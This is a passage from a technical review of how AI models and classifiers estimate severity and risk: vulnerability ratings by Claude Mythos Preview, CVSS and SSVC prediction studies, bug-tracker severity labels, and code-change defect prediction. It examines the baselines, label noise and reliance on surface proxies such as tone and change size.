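Reviewers who check only highly rated findings can catch overestimates, but not serious flaws that the model rated Medium or Low. Suppose a model rates 500 serious and 500 minor flaws and gets 100 of each wrong. It will call 500 flaws serious, but 100 of those are minor. Reviewers who check only those 500 will lower a fifth of the ratings and raise none, even though the model overrates as many flaws as it underrates. The 493 lowered ratings show that Mythos Preview often rated flaws too high, but not that it overrated flaws more often than it underrated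 them.

Reviewers checked very few of the lower ratings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidate bugs by 22 May. Most of those must have been among the 1,752 with high ratings. The model had rated about 16,800 others Medium or Low.

The reviewers may also have seen the model's rating before choosing their own. Anthropic records that rating on the report before any outside review, and says the firms reproduce the flaw and "re-assess its severity". Its descriptions of the process do not mention hiding the rating from reviewers. A reviewer who sees a proposed rating may stay close to it, which would inflate agreement but would not explain the 493 ratings that reviewers lowered.

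### The November ratings

By November 2026, the dashboard recorded up to three ratings for each finding, from the model, an outside firm and the maintainer. It compared the model's rating with the firm's for 1,868 findings.

| Model's rating | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (302) | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High (1,128) | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
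| Medium (404) | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low (34) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The two ratings match exactly for 88.0% of findings and are within one level for 97.9%. A model that always answered "High" would have matched 65.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.78.

The firms lowered 169 of the model's ratings and raised 56. Critical was the model's least reliable label. The firms kept only 56% of its Critical ratings and moved most of the others to High, but they kept 96% of its High ratings. Of the 438 findings that the model rated Medium or Low, the firms raised 38 to High or Critical, including three that went from Low to Critical.

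Measured as in May, 96.0% of the findings that the model rated High or Critical stayed in that range, compared with 68.9% earlier. This does not show that the model's ratings improved after May, because the table covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a list of flaws that the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to High and Critical findings, so a finding that a firm lowers to Medium is less likely to reach the ledger.

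The totals support this explanation. Reviewers had lowered 493 findings from the top two levels by May, but the November table contains only 57 such cases. Unless the firms later raised hundreds of them back, most of the 493 are missing from the table. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, more than three times as many as the table covers.

Anthropic attributes the firms' lower ratings to maintainers often having their own severity rules, which the firms take into account but the model does not have. If that is right, many of the overestimates come from missing information rather than misread code. Anthropic could check this by giving the model each project's rules and having it rate the findings again.

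In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a blog post for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity points out that the ledger omits CVSS vectors. Without them, readers cannot see which judgement made a rating too high, or whether the model and the firms used the same method. Anthropic's glossary defines severity only as the assessor's "rating of impact", which does not specify whether ease of attack should raise the rating.

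Many of the model's ratings get no outside check. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 findings without review by a firm. If a maintainer disagrees with the severity, Anthropic generally defers to them.

### A few lines of code

Access to code may help little if the model sees only a fragment. In *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked with Cisco to find a model that companies could run on their own machines, without sending confidential code to an outside provider. They took C and C++ functions from Big-Vul, a public collection of vulnerable code, and kept only those 50 to 300 characters long, or a few lines each. They asked small or older models for each flaw's CVSS score, with up to three scored examples in the prompt.

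The researchers measured mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and published scores. They conclude that CodeLlama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, can approximate the best results from a cloud model. They do not compare the models with a trivial baseline, but one can be calculated from their data. Always answering the average score, about 6.1, gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the published scores. The table compares each model's lowest error with that baseline, which varies because the tests used different samples.

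| Model | Lowest mean squared error | Always answering the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.08 | 3.20 |
| CodeLlama2-13B | 4.90 | 3.28 |
| CodeLlama2-7B | 5.86 | 2.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.72 | 3.50 |
| gpt-oss | 32.43 | 3.80 |

Every model that a company could run itself did worse than the constant answer. GPT-4o mini, the cloud model, beat it by 0.12, which could easily be chance with 300 test items, especially as it is the best result from 18 configurations. The result for gpt-oss is not far from what always answering 0 would give (about 39), so it may reflect a failure to do the task more than poor judgement of severity.

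A fragment this short rarely shows who can supply the function's input or what privileges the program has. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues acknowledge that their snippets leave out most of the surrounding project. They also warn that Big-Vul's noisy labels may encourage models to learn superficial correlations, and that the models may have seen these public vulnerabilities in training. The results are poor even though any memorised scores would have inflated them.

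In a separate test balanced across severity levels, GPT-4o mini almost never predicted Critical and often rated Critical flaws as None or Medium. Most errors on bug bounty reports went the other way and overrated severity. This difference fits the idea that reporters' narratives push scores up, since a code fragment contains no claims about impact. But the models and the task also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the narrative.

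We also cannot attribute the difference between this study's results and Anthropic's to the amount of code alone, because Mythos Preview is a far stronger model and could run the programs as well as read them.

### The same flaw in different products

The same flaw can have different consequences depending on how the vulnerable code is deployed. An attacker who takes over a service running as administrator can do more damage than one who takes over the same service running with few privileges. Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, built a benchmark around such differences. They collected vulnerabilities from 2025 with their original CVSS vectors and named specific products or services each one affects. Security experts then scored each vulnerability for the named product or service, and the models had to do the same.

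Levi and colleagues at IBM used the benchmark to test their own CyberPal 2.0 models, which were trained on security tasks. On their scale, 1 is a perfect result and each point of average error lowers the result by 0.1. The best CyberPal models reached 0.834, so they missed the experts' score by 1.66 points on average. Misreading confidentiality added about as much to the score in the earlier web application example.

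The results lack a baseline that leaves the original score unchanged. If the experts typically changed scores by less than 1.66 points, copying the original score would beat every model on the benchmark. Without that baseline, the results do not show whether the models took the product into account at all.

The improvement from security training is also hard to interpret. The general model gpt-oss-20B had an average error of 2.62 points, while the CyberPal model built from it had 1.66. But Levi and colleagues counted any answer without a readable score as a 10-point error. If gpt-oss-20B had given no readable score in about 12% of cases and otherwise done as well as CyberPal, its average error would still have been 2.62. They do not separate unreadable answers from misjudged severity.

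A sensitivity test would show more directly whether a model uses the deployment. The web application flaw with a score of 5.4 assumes that attackers can reach the application over the internet. If a company made the application reachable only from the same local network, Attack Vector would change from Network to Adjacent, Exploitability would fall from 2.835 to 2.068, and the flaw's score for that company would be 4.6. A model should therefore lower its score by 0.8 points when only the description of network access changes. An average error of 1.66 points across a benchmark is weak evidence of whether a model can make adjustments of this size, because its scores can be consistently too high or too low and still change by the right amount.

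### Deciding how soon to act

Some organisations need to know how urgently to respond more than they need a score. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and Carnegie Mellon University developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) for this purpose. An analyst answers four questions:

- **Exploitation:** are attackers already using the flaw?
- **Automatable:** can they automate the attack?
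- **Technical Impact:** how much damage can it do to the system?
- **Mission & Wellbeing:** how much could it harm the organisation's work or people's wellbeing?

A decision tree turns the answers into one of four outcomes. "Track" means monitoring the flaw, "Track*" monitoring it more closely, "Attend" taking some action, and "Act" fixing it immediately. The same flaw may require different responses from a power plant and a leisure centre.

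In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on 384 vulnerabilities, using 12 prompt styles and three invented organisations: a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre. The models answered the four questions, and a program applied the decision tree to their answers. The reference answers for the first three questions came from CISA's assessments.

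Gemini gave about 22,200 correct outcomes and 11,900 false alarms, defined as outcomes more urgent than the reference. The other three models gave more false alarms than correct outcomes, and DeepSeek-R1 gave about 26,600 false alarms. In the power plant scenario, Cohen's kappa between the models' outcomes and the reference was only 0.06 to 0.10.

All four models also overestimated urgency more often than they underestimated it. This is weaker evidence of a bias towards urgency than it seems, because the most common reference outcome was "Track", the lowest level. Any error on those items is an overestimate, so even random answers would tend to err upwards.

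Fewer than half of GPT-4o mini's answers apparently led to a counted outcome. The model received 41,472 queries and gave about 6,300 false alarms, with fewer correct outcomes and fewer underestimates than false alarms. Many of the other answers may have been "Unknown", which the prompts encouraged when models lacked information.

The models did best on Exploitation, where the highest F1 score was 0.79. F1 combines how many cases a model finds with how often it is right, and a perfect score is 1. The prompts could contain direct evidence of exploitation, such as public reports of attacks. The best scores on the other questions were 0.66 for Automatable, 0.65 for Technical Impact and 0.43 for Mission & Wellbeing, which depends most on the organisation.

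That low score may partly reflect the reference answers. In *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, a follow-up with three of the same models, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues explain that the reference for Mission & Wellbeing is the level they assigned to each organisation, which is High for the power plant whatever the flaw. The reference label itself therefore follows a surface proxy. A model that always answered "High" on seeing "power plant" would score perfectly, and one that recognised a flaw as too minor to disrupt the plant would be marked wrong.

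The follow-up also compared the models' accuracy on vulnerabilities published before and after their training data ended. The models tended to do better on the newer ones, so memorised answers probably do not explain much of their accuracy. Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that outdated assessments in the training data may have caused errors on older flaws. The two groups also contained different flaws, so the newer ones may have been easier.

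The original experiment paired each vulnerability with all three organisations, so it could also serve as a sensitivity test. Researchers could take flaws in software essential to each organisation and count how often a model's Mission & Wellbeing answer rises when a power plant replaces the leisure centre. Adding flaws in software the plant could easily do without would show whether the answer depends on what the software does there or only on the words "power plant".

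## Severity levels in software bug trackers

Most bugs are not security flaws, and no formula sets their severity. In Bugzilla, a bug tracker that Mozilla and the Eclipse programming environment have used, the person reporting a bug picks a level from a list: blocker, critical, major, normal, minor or trivial. Another option, enhancement, marks feature requests. In the definitions reproduced in *Severity Prediction for Bug Reports Using Multi-Aspect Features* (Dao and Yang, 2021), "normal" covers some loss of functionality under specific circumstances and "minor" covers a minor loss of function or a problem with an easy workaround, so many bugs would fit both.

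"Normal" is also the default. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026) found it on 67.3% of 361,006 Eclipse reports. Some reporters must have chosen it deliberately, but the data do not show which, so many researchers leave out reports marked "normal". More than 90% of reports keep their original severity level until the bug is resolved, according to earlier work that Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015) cite in *On the unreliability of bug severity data*. Still, 16 of the 21 developers whom Tian and colleagues surveyed consider the severity field always or most of the time when fixing a bug.

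The recorded label is therefore usually the one first chosen by the person who wrote the report. Someone annoyed by a bug may describe it angrily and pick a high level for the same reason. The report's tone would then predict its label even if the tone were unrelated to the bug's consequences.

### How far reporters agree

Several people often report the same bug, and developers mark the extra reports as duplicates. Tian and colleagues compared the severity levels within these groups of reports, leaving out the level "normal".

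| Project | Duplicate reports | Share in groups with conflicting levels | Agreement among people (alpha) | Agreement of a classifier with people (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOffice | 422 | 28.9% | 0.538 | 0.415 |
| Mozilla | 1,471 | 36.6% | 0.675 | 0.556 |
| Eclipse | 4,965 | 50.8% | 0.595 | 0.510 |

The often-repeated finding that about half of duplicate bug reports have conflicting severity levels is for Eclipse alone, and the figure for the three projects together is 46%. A report counts as conflicting if any other report in its group of duplicates has a different level, even one step away. Two of the researchers read 437 conflicting groups and judged that 95% described a single problem. In some cases, the same person had filed the same bug twice with different levels.

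Disagreement of this kind limits a model's measured accuracy. Suppose two people who report the same bug choose the same level half the time, roughly as in Eclipse, and an ideal model always gives the level most popular among that bug's reporters. If a share p of reporters choose that level, two reporters both choose it with probability p². This cannot exceed 0.5, the probability that they agree on any level, so p is at most √0.5, or about 71%. The ideal model would match between 50% and 71% of the recorded labels, and the rest would count as its errors.

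A model could exceed that limit by predicting which level the reporter would pick instead of judging how severe the bug is. If alarmed reporters use alarmed language and pick high levels, a model that follows the language will match more labels than one that works out the bug's consequences. High accuracy on such data could therefore indicate that the model relies on a surface proxy.

Tian and colleagues propose measuring how well a classifier agrees with people relative to how well people agree with each other. They use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels, so confusing blocker with trivial counts 16 times as much as confusing blocker with critical. Their best classifier's alpha was 77% to 86% of the human alpha. They call this "77-86 % agreement", but it is a ratio of two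 alphas, not the share of labels that matched.

Training on noisy labels also makes classifiers less reliable. When Tian and colleagues replaced 20% of the consistent training reports with conflicting ones, the alpha of all four classifiers fell below 0.667, the usual minimum for reliable data. This affects much of the field, since Eclipse and Mozilla are the projects researchers use most, according to *Learning Software Bug Reports* (Long, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a review of 204 studies.

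### Predictors that use tone on purpose

Researchers have long built surface proxies into severity predictors deliberately. In 2008, Menzies and Marcus trained a rule learner on informative words from NASA defect reports. Words like "crash" suggest high severity, and words like "typo" suggest low severity. Later predictors also used the emotion expressed in reports. *Analyzing emotion words to predict severity of software bugs* (2017) combines a dictionary of positive and negative terms with a word-count classifier. Yang, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *An Emotion Similarity Based Severity Prediction of Software Bugs*, used the similarity of emotion between reports. *Deep Neural Network-Based Severity Prediction of Bug Reports* (2019) gives a neural network an emotion score along with the text.

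Dao and Yang measured how much such features add. Their neural network classified Eclipse and Mozilla bug reports as severe (blocker, critical or major) or non-severe (minor or trivial). It always received the words of the report's summary line. They added different combinations of three other inputs: a sentiment score, the reporter's standing in the project's discussions, and four indicators of report quality. The indicators were the number of steps to reproduce the bug, the number of attachments, the length of the report, and the length of any stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program failed).

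| Features besides the words | F1 without sentiment | F1 with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality | 0.812 | 0.811 |
| Reporter's standing | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Both | 0.813 | 0.817 |

Sentiment changed F1 by less than half a point in each comparison and lowered it in one. Report quality added slightly more, between 0.4 and 0.8 points. All of these F1 scores overstate performance because most of the reports were severe. Based on the counts that Dao and Yang publish, labeling every report severe would give an average F1 of 0.793. It would also give an accuracy of 66.6%, compared with 75.6% for the full model.

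Tone may still matter despite the small gain, because the network already received the words as input, and they convey much of the tone. Sentiment scores are also a crude measure of tone. The tool Dao and Yang used gave a negative score to a calm report about an e-mail program quoting the wrong message, perhaps because describing any fault requires negative words. The quality indicators also reflect more than style. A stack trace, for example, makes a report longer but is also evidence that the program failed.

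General lists of positive and negative words do even worse. Aziz (2025), in *A Lexicon-Based Approach for Software Bug Severity Classification*, tested one on Eclipse reports. It labeled 61% of all reports severe, but only 24.7% of those were severe, compared with 23.9% of all reports, so its selections were hardly better than random. Its F1 for severe bugs was 0.355, which was higher than the 0.120 of the best conventional classifier, trained on Firefox reports, but lower than the 0.386 that labeling every report severe would have scored.

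In Aziz's examples, "dangerous", "virus" and "malicious" appeared only in non-severe Firefox reports, while "awesome" appeared only in severe Eclipse ones. "Alarm" was among the most common negative words in the Firefox data, but those data include many reports about a calendar, where an alarm is presumably a reminder. Aziz argues that words such as "harsh" and "annoy" "should appear with the Severe bugs" because they show frustration. This makes the reporter's mood part of the definition of severity, but a harmless bug can be very annoying.

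### Eleven classifiers on the same reports

Kanatov and colleagues tested whether language models small enough for a laptop predict Eclipse labels better than cheaper classifiers. They left out normal reports and enhancements, merged blocker with critical, and sampled about equally from the four remaining levels. They compared eleven configurations on the same 2,000 reports:

- six TF-IDF baselines
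- CodeBERT, a fine-tuned model with 125 million parameters that outputs a label instead of writing text
- Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each tested zero-shot and after fine-tuning on 16,000 reports.

The table shows one of the word-count classifiers, which combines the predictions of four others, and the five remaining configurations. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four severity levels.

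| Model | Macro-F1 | Recall: Critical | Recall: Major | Recall: Minor | Recall: Trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined word counts | 0.479 | 51.3% | 31.1% | 45.8% | 66.0% |
| CodeBERT | 0.518 | 47.1% | 44.0% | 51.1% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3, zero-shot | 0.305 | 16.2% | 45.0% | 82.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, zero-shot | 0.321 | 12.7% | 36.6% | 88.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 0.526 | 35.8% | 70.7% | 49.3% | 54.6% |
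| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned | 0.485 | 69.1% | 33.5% | 21.4% | 82.7% |

Every word-count classifier scored between 0.430 and 0.489, higher than both zero-shot models. Fine-tuned Llama 3 scored about the same as CodeBERT, which is about sixty times smaller and took 49 milliseconds per report, compared with 1.31 seconds for Llama 3. Of the 654 reports that only one of these two models classified correctly, Llama 3 classified 336 and CodeBERT 318.

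On this benchmark, associations between words and past labels predict the labels better than a general model's knowledge of software does. As with short vulnerability descriptions, this result mainly reflects the benchmark. The classifiers had learned how Eclipse reporters use the four levels, while the zero-shot models had only a one-line definition of each, which may not match how reporters use them. The prompt defined Critical as a crash, data loss or a security vulnerability, but about a third of the Critical reports came from the "blocker" level. A reporter might choose "blocker" for a bug that stops their work but involves none of those three things, and a model that applied the definition correctly would then be marked wrong.

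Macro-F1 was 0.221 higher for Llama 3 and 0.164 higher for Qwen 2.5 after fine-tuning, but Kanatov and colleagues warn against crediting the whole gain to training because the two setups also used different model versions, prompt formats and software. Even the best configuration matched only 52.7% of the labels, and it is unclear how many of the mismatches were model errors. Tian and colleagues' Eclipse figure suggests that the highest achievable agreement may be well below 100%, but it comes from duplicate reports with five severity levels, whereas Kanatov and colleagues used a balanced sample with four. Kanatov and colleagues also found 41 descriptions that appeared under several bug numbers with conflicting levels, which made some mismatches unavoidable.

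### Repeated reports and common levels

The public dataset also contained 60,000 repeated rows. As a result, 159 of the 2,000 test reports had the same text as a training report. Two of the word-count classifiers, a random forest and XGBoost, had largely memorised the labels of these reports. They classified 86% and 87% of them correctly, but only 46% and 44% of the others. Fine-tuned Llama 3 did only slightly better on the repeated reports than on the others, with 56% correct compared with 52%.

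Removing the repeats lowered the word-count scores by 0.005 to 0.031 and CodeBERT's by 0.010, and barely changed the language models' scores. The order of the main groups stayed the same, so memorisation does not explain why word counts beat the zero-shot models. But it could change the order when scores are closer, and a comparison that leaves the repeats in will tend to overstate how well word counts perform.

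The mix of levels matters more. In the full collection, Major makes up 48.6% of the four-level reports and Trivial only 6.6%. Kanatov and colleagues estimated how the models would score on that mix, assuming that each model's pattern of errors within each level stayed the same. CodeBERT fell to 0.462, while fine-tuned Llama 3 stayed at 0.517. Llama 3 often mislabels reports from other levels as Major, which lowers its score less where Major is common. Its lead in this estimate may therefore come more from defaulting to Major than from better judgement of severity.

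### A drift towards Minor

The zero-shot models tended to underrate severity, unlike the models that overrated bug bounty reports. Of the 2,000 reports, 491 were Minor, but Llama 3 labeled 1,276 as Minor and Qwen 2.5 labeled 1,353. The models identified only 16% and 13% of the Critical reports, respectively, though 74% and 70% of their Critical labels were correct.

The models overrate some bugs and underrate others. Trivial is the lowest level, so any wrong label for a Trivial report is an overestimate, and Llama 3 mislabelled 96% of these reports. Both models moved reports from the two ends of the scale towards Minor. The models in the bounty study also avoided the lowest level, but their scores clustered around High. A model that defaults to one level when unsure, with that level depending on the task and prompt, could produce both patterns even if alarming words had no effect on its labels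 in either case.

Some of the drift may come from the way Kanatov and colleagues read the answers. Their program looked for a label in the requested format, then for any of the four label names, and recorded Minor if it found none. Empty responses and answers such as "Blocker" or "High" therefore counted as Minor. The team did not keep the raw responses, so nobody can count these cases. They probably do not account for the whole pattern, because the program recorded Minor for Llama 3 on 83% of the Minor reports but only 58% of the others. Still, the true drift could be much smaller than it appears in the table. The program could also raise labels, because it searched for "Critical" first and would record a badly formatted answer of "Minor, not Critical" as Critical.

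Fine-tuning removed the drift towards Minor, but Llama 3 then favoured Major, while Qwen 2.5 favoured the two extremes. Qwen 2.5 correctly labelled 69% of Critical reports but labelled 279 of the 491 Minor ones Trivial. Kanatov and colleagues trained both models on the same reports with the same settings, but only once each, so the difference may be partly chance.

Larger models can also err in opposite directions on the same text. Soltaniani, Razzaq and Ghafari (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction*, gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same prompt asking whether a bug report concerned security. Averaged over five projects, GPT-4.1 identified 23% of the security reports and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, while Gemini identified 74% and wrongly flagged 18%. The task was not severity labeling, but the results show that the direction of the errors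 does not depend only on the reports. If both models respond to the same alarming words, their thresholds must be very different.

### Testing with edited or duplicate reports

Kanatov, Aziz, Dao and their colleagues all scored reports as people had filed them. Their results show that words, and to a lesser extent length and tone, help predict the recorded level. These results cannot show whether a language model would change its label if a reporter described the same bug more calmly, more briefly or in a different format.

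Asking a model for its reasons would not settle whether it relies on surface proxies, either. Kanatov and colleagues offer their classifier in a tool called CyberTriage. After the classifier chooses a label, a second model writes a technical justification for it, with instructions not to disagree. The researchers expect the second model to justify wrong labels as readily as right ones.

*How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?* (2026) tests how removing parts of a bug report changes a model's output when the model tries to fix the bug. The same method could show which section of a report most affects its severity label. It could not isolate the effect of tone, because deleting a sentence removes its facts along with its wording. Testing tone would require changing a report's tone while keeping its facts, then comparing its severity label with the label for a neutral paraphrase.

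Duplicate reports offer a partial substitute, because different people have described the same bug in their own words. A researcher could have a model label every report in Tian and colleagues' groups of duplicates. If the labels depend on the bug, they should mostly match within each group. If they vary with the severity level each reporter chose, the model may be responding to how the reporter wrote. It may also be responding to different facts, since one reporter may have noticed that the bug destroys files while another saw only an error message. The researcher would therefore have to read the reports and keep only groups in which they all state the same consequences.

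## The risk of code changes and the size of the change

When a developer submits a change to a program, companies want to predict whether it will cause a problem later. Researchers call this just-in-time defect prediction. An early warning lets colleagues review or test the change while its author still remembers the details, and some companies block the riskiest changes during busy periods. The obvious surface proxy for risk is the size of the change, usually measured as the number of lines it adds.

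### How a change gets its label

Nobody knows at submission whether a change is defective, so researchers label changes based on later events. Most use a method called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. They first find changes that fixed a defect by searching developers' notes for words like "fixed" or for a bug number that they can check in the bug tracker. For each line that the fix altered, they then find the earlier change that last touched it. They label those earlier changes "defective" and treat changes that no fix leads back to as clean.

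The last change to a line may have only renamed a variable there, long after an earlier change introduced the defect. Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2022) call inaccurate labels a "severe threat to the validity" of this research. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about half of the changes SZZ identifies as introducing defects actually did so. These errors may also make size look like a better predictor than it is. A change that touches 2,000 lines becomes the latest change to all of them, so SZZ can wrongly trace many later fixes to it.

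### A model that only counts added lines

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. It described each change with 14 factors, including the lines added, the files touched and the developer's experience. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these factors into a probability, found 64% of the defective changes, and 34% of the changes it flagged were defective. Touching more files and adding more lines relative to a file's length generally raised the predicted risk.

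Large changes also take longer to review. Kamei and colleagues calculated what share of defective changes reviewers would find if they could review only a fifth of all changed lines and started with the changes most likely to be defective. The reviewers would find 5% in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, far below the 20% expected from a random order. Ranking changes by predicted risk per line raised these figures to 28% and 43%.

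By 2021, researchers had built neural networks that take the changed code and the developer's note as input. *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested two of them, DeepJIT and CC2Vec, on 310,370 changes from six open-source projects. It compared them with LApredict, a logistic regression that uses only the number of added lines.

| Project | LApredict | Better of DeepJIT and CC2Vec | Logistic regression with 14 factors |
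|---|---|---|---|
| Qt | 0.7438 | 0.6936 | 0.6651 |
| OpenStack | 0.7491 | 0.7227 | 0.7248 |
| Gerrit | 0.7495 | 0.7025 | 0.6570 |
| Average of all six projects | 0.7246 | 0.7065 | 0.6726 |

Each score is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective change receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. LApredict always ranks a change with more added lines as riskier, so its average of 0.7246 means that the defective change had more added lines in about 72% of such pairs, counting ties as half. Its lead comes from the three projects listed by name. On the other three, the published averages imply 0.702 for LApredict and 0.710 for DeepJIT.

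Zeng and colleagues also found that DeepJIT's published program did not use the contents of the changed code. It replaced each changed file with the same fixed label, up to ten per change, so the network received little more than the developer's note and a count of files. This version predicted defects better than one that used the code.

A separate study, *JITLine*, also weakened the case for CC2Vec. It reports that CC2Vec had been trained on the test changes, though without their labels. Excluding them lowered CC2Vec's F-measure (F1) by 38.5% on OpenStack and 45.7% on Qt.

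*Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) added features describing the development process and the code's syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure. Combining all the features improved the correlation between predicted and actual labels by 21% on average. However, one of the most useful new features was the number of nodes added to the syntax tree, which is a finer measure of the change's size.

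Guo, Gao and Jiang (2024), in *An Empirical Study on JIT Defect Prediction Based on BERT-style Model*, fine-tuned two small language models on 99,412 changes from Zeng and colleagues' collection. The better one, CodeBERT, had an average F1 of 0.48. Labelling every change defective would score about 0.43 if the test changes had the same share of defective changes as the whole set.

### The chance of a defect and the damage it does

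The size of a code change is legitimate evidence of how likely it is to contain a defect, because every added line is another place to make a mistake. If each line independently had a 0.1% chance of introducing a defect, a 10-line change would be defective about 1% of the time and a 500-line change about 39% of the time. This calculation does not estimate how much damage a defect would do.

The usual labels also don't record how much damage a defect causes. Kamei and colleagues gave every defect the same weight because the severity levels in bug trackers "tend to be unreliable". SZZ gives the same label to a change that misaligns a button and a change that leaks customer data, so a model could predict these labels perfectly without any information about consequences.

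Suppose a developer edits one line of a permission check, so that any logged-in visitor can open a page of customer records that was previously limited to administrators. Another developer uses a tool to rename a function, which changes 2,000 lines in 400 files. The figures below are invented.

| | One-line permission change | 2,000-line automatic renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect | 2% | 10% |
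| Damage if defective | Customers can read each other's records | A page fails until someone reverses the change |
| Cost of that damage | 5,000 working hours | 20 working hours |
| Expected cost | 100 hours | 2 hours |

The renaming is five times as likely as the permission change to cause a defect, but its expected damage is one-fiftieth as large. LApredict would rank the renaming as riskier. With these figures, that ranking is correct for the chance of a defect but wrong for both the damage a defect would do and the expected damage.

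Size could be a poor guide even to the chance that a change introduces a defect. An automatic renaming that changes 2,000 lines may be much safer than 2,000 lines of new code, because in many programming languages the compiler rejects a program that still uses the old name. SZZ could still label the renaming defective if somebody later fixed an old bug on one of the renamed lines.

Small changes can cause defects. Zeng and colleagues describe a case in which a developer of the code review tool Gerrit changed a single line, replacing a call that returned a complete list of references with a variable that sometimes held only part of it. Developers noticed the defect two years later. LApredict would give a one-line change one of its lowest risk scores. Kamei and colleagues' model also tended to miss defective changes that touched few files.

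The size of a change may still be related to the damage it does. A faulty change to many files may well affect more users than a faulty change to one. Kamei, Zeng and their colleagues did not measure how bad the defects were, so we cannot tell from their studies.

### What Prime Video found beyond size

Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, stops all software changes during major live broadcasts, although only about 5% of changes lead to an incident report. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to hold back only the risky ones. They labelled 149 changes risky because engineers had identified them as the cause of an incident in a mandatory post-incident report, and counted another 2,831 as safe. These labels should be more reliable than SZZ's, and they exclude defects too minor to prompt a report, but they don't grade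 incidents by severity.

In the main system, XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, used 28 features to predict whether a code change was risky. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, only helped produce these features, by measuring the code and classifying the purpose of each change, for example as a correction. Conventional tools produced the other features by counting violations of coding style. The researchers repeatedly trained XGBoost on nine tenths of the changes and tested it on the rest.

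| Features used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
| All except the size of the change | 0.888 | 0.822 | 0.848 |
| All except code structure | 0.873 | 0.736 | 0.781 |
| Only the size of the change | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.565 |
| Only code structure | 0.853 | 0.778 | 0.809 |
| Only purpose and style | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.743 |

A classifier that used only the size of a change did better than flagging every change, which would give an F1 of 0.095. Adding the other features raised its F1 by 0.281, and once the classifier had them, size added nothing measurable. Kurup and colleagues conclude that a change's structural complexity matters more than its size.

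That conclusion goes somewhat further than the comparison allows. The "code structure" group measures the size of the files as well as their complexity, because it includes the number of lines, classes and functions along with nesting depth and the number of possible paths through the code. The researchers also averaged the measurements across the files in a change. If they did this for added lines, the 2,000-line renaming in 400 files would count as five lines, which would make size a weaker predictor than in Zeng and colleagues' study.

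XGBoost may also have recognised particular files. A file's number of lines and functions can almost identify it, and random splits can put changes to the same file in both training and test data. Since some files cause more incidents than others, the classifier could do well without judging the change, much as the X-ray classifier did by recognising the hospital. Kurup and colleagues leave testing on later changes to future work and do not say whether the safe changes came from the same software packages as the risky ones. On ApacheJIT, a public dataset with different projects and labels, the same method reached an F1 of 0.771.

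### Language models that rate the change themselves

Kurup and colleagues also asked language models to classify each change as risky or safe. The models received the changed code, its description, the extracted features and some business context. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six labelled examples, had a recall of 0.779, about the same as XGBoost's, but a precision of 0.157. It must have flagged about 740 changes, a quarter of the total, while XGBoost flagged about 127.

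This looks like the overestimation of bug bounty reports, but the comparison favours XGBoost. XGBoost had learned from thousands of labelled changes how rare incidents are, and the researchers chose its threshold to maximise F1. Kurup and colleagues do not report whether the language models flagged large changes more often. The prompt stated the size of each change, so the models could easily have relied on it.

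*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that Meta trained to predict which code changes would cause a "SEV", its term for a severe fault that affects users. The label therefore includes a severity threshold, but it does not distinguish degrees of severity above it. Meta's existing logistic regression, which uses the size of the change among other factors, caught 27.9% of these faults when it blocked the 10% of changes it rated riskiest. A fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters caught 1.52 times as many, or about 42%. Without fine-tuning, the same model caught 0.81 times as many as the regression.

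Since the regression already accounts for size, the fine-tuned model's gain probably comes from something in the text other than size. Abreu and colleagues hoped that a model that reads the code would do better on changes that only add comments. These changes cannot cause a fault, but the regression may flag them because of the file they are in. A set of them, some short and some very long, would make a good invariance test.

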